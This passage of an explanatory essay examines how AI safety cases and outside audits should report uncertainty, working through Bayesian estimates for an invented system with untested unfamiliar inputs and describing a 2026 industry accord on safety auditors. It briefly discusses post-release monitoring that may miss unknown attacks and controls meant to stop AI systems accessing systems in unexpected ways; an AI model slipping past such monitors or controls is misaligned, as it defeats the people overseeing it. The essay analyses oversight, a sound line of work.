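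Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company help look for defeaters, because developers who write a safety case want it to succeed. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution each argue one side. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system, in which the reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm the system was safe.

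The drawback is that anyone with an objection, even a weak one, can delay a release. To limit the delay, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how easy they are to investigate, and how much they affect the overall case. This works only for objections that someone can investigate, and a developer may be tempted to label the others residual doubt and proceed.

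Residual doubts are supposed to be minor, and the developer must assess the risk they pose before accepting them. But Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing that risk. For the invented system, the assessment would require a view on q, which the assessors disagree about, so B could honestly call the doubt minor and C could honestly disagree.

### The test that would resolve it

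Suppose testers draw 1,000 inputs at random from the untested 2% and the system handles all of them correctly. Each assessor updates by Bayes' rule, with A still assuming that q equals p:

| Assessor | Expected R after 10,000 familiar passes | After 990,000 more familiar passes | After 1,000 unfamiliar passes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
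| C | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

The three estimates now agree to within about 0.00003, and all three assessors would release the system. Someone who made no assumption about q could also be reassured, because the upper end of a 95% interval for R would fall from 0.0203 to about 0.0004.

Far fewer tests would be enough to change the decision. After three clean passes on unfamiliar inputs, C would expect R to be below 0.005 but would still see about a one-in-three chance that it was higher, so many people would want more passes. Twenty clean passes on unfamiliar inputs would raise C's confidence that R was below 0.005 from about 25% to 99.7%, whereas another 990,000 on familiar inputs would raise it by only half a percentage point.

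Twenty tests would also go a long way under conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor will say only that there is a 10% chance that q is at most 0.001. The worst prior puts the other 90% just above 0.245, the value at which R reaches 0.005. After 20 clean passes, the assessor's confidence that q is at most 0.245 is

(0.1 × 0.999²⁰) / (0.1 × 0.999²⁰ + 0.9 × 0.755²⁰) ≈ 97%.

If the system failed on 300 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, B and C would both expect R to be about 0.006 and withhold the system. If it failed on 100, they would both expect R to be about 0.0021 and release it. A would then have to give up the assumption that the two failure rates are equal, because it plainly doesn't fit well with no failures in 10,000 familiar inputs and 100 in 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

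### When nobody can run the test

These calculations assume a random sample of unfamiliar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs that testers think of before release may be easier than the ones they miss. A pilot release would provide a real sample. About 1,000 inputs from ordinary use would include around 20 unfamiliar ones, on which B would expect two failures and C would expect ten. A pilot may be acceptable for a system that handles airline bookings, but not for one whose failures could kill people.

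Rare catastrophes are also hard to rule out by testing. If society could tolerate failure on at most one in a million unfamiliar inputs, testers would need to run about three million such inputs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system met that standard.

Some claims are about things that nobody can sample in advance. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can't test an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks that no one has thought of yet. The template they studied relies on monitoring after release instead. But developers can't be sure that monitoring will detect unknown kinds of attack, and they can't easily estimate the risk if it doesn't. Drills are similarly limited as evidence of how executives will act, because executives may follow a shutdown procedure in an exercise but hesitate when it would cost the company money.

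A developer who cannot test q may be able to make it matter less. Suppose a filter passed 90% of the unfamiliar inputs to a human, who handled them safely. Only 0.2% of inputs would then be both unfamiliar and handled by the AI system. Even if the system failed on all of them, R would be at most about 0.0023, and A, B and C could all support release without agreeing about q. They would need evidence that the filter catches 90%, which is also a claim about unfamiliar inputs. But the developer could also restrict the system to a fixed list of tasks, and that restriction would be easier to check.

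If the developer can neither run the test nor change the system, the disagreement remains. Whoever makes the decision then has to use either a range of estimates and a stated rule for deciding, or a single combined estimate whose weights they are willing to defend.

### What the report should contain

None of the four approaches is enough alone, but a report can combine their useful parts. It should begin with the data, including what the tests left out. For the invented system, it would report 10,000 tests on familiar inputs with no failures, and no tests on the other 2% of use. The report should then give each assumption that a competent assessor is prepared to defend, along with the reasons for it, the resulting estimate and the decision that follows.

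| Assumption about q | Reason offered | Expected R | Decision if release is worth 1 − 200R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to p | The same AI system handles both kinds of input | 0.0001 | Release |
| Beta(1,9) | Experience with other AI systems | 0.0021 | Release |
| Uniform | This system is too new for the comparison | 0.0101 | Withhold |
| None | No tests on unfamiliar inputs | Anywhere from 0 to about 0.02 | Withhold under maximin; release to a quarter of users under minimax regret |

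The most useful addition would be the value of q at which the decision changes. Here, release stops being worthwhile when q rises above about 0.25. Assessors who can't agree on an exact value for q might still agree on whether it is above 0.25. The figure also helps readers see which disagreements they can ignore, such as the one between A and B.

The author should name the unresolved defeater, say which test would answer it and explain why nobody has run that test. If the report also gives a combined figure, readers need the pooling rule and the weights. Organisers of earthquake studies under the SSHAC guidelines already expect experts to justify such weights.

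Assessors should record their estimates before they discuss them. If B and C each moved halfway toward the other's estimate, both would report a risk of about 0.006, and a reader who saw only those figures might mistake a compromise for two independent findings. Where the evidence is confidential, the report can at least state which conclusions depend on it, as METR does.

This need not make reports much longer. The table has four rows, and a chart could show the same estimates against a line at 0.005. Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for executives, who may have little time and technical background.

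### What standards and auditors' commitments cover

Current standards cover parts of this. STREAM covers notable disagreements, while NIST's guidance extends only to questions similar to those in the test. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how developers of the most advanced AI systems should assess confidence in a safety case.

Outside auditors may soon write many more of these reports. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor an AI system's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and a board committee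 that receives the findings. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

In December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
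| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies have not committed to a deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments covers how auditors should report their assumptions, their uncertainty or any disagreement among them.

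Under the accord, the auditors are to assess whether the controls work, which is also a narrower task than judging how risky an AI system is. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these include controls to ensure that AI systems "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Even if an auditor confirmed that a control had stopped every attempt in a test, two readers could still disagree about how it would perform against other kinds of attempts, because that depends, as with q, on cases the auditor did not test.

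Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and significant findings, so that readers know how far to trust them. Desai's company sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules, but the point about scope is sound, because readers could easily mistake a favourable report on familiar inputs for one on the whole system.

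A statement of scope would show readers that the tests left out 2% of the invented system's use. Readers would also need to know what the auditor assumed about that 2%, and whether a different reasonable assumption would have changed the conclusion. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could require auditors to report both without waiting for legislation.
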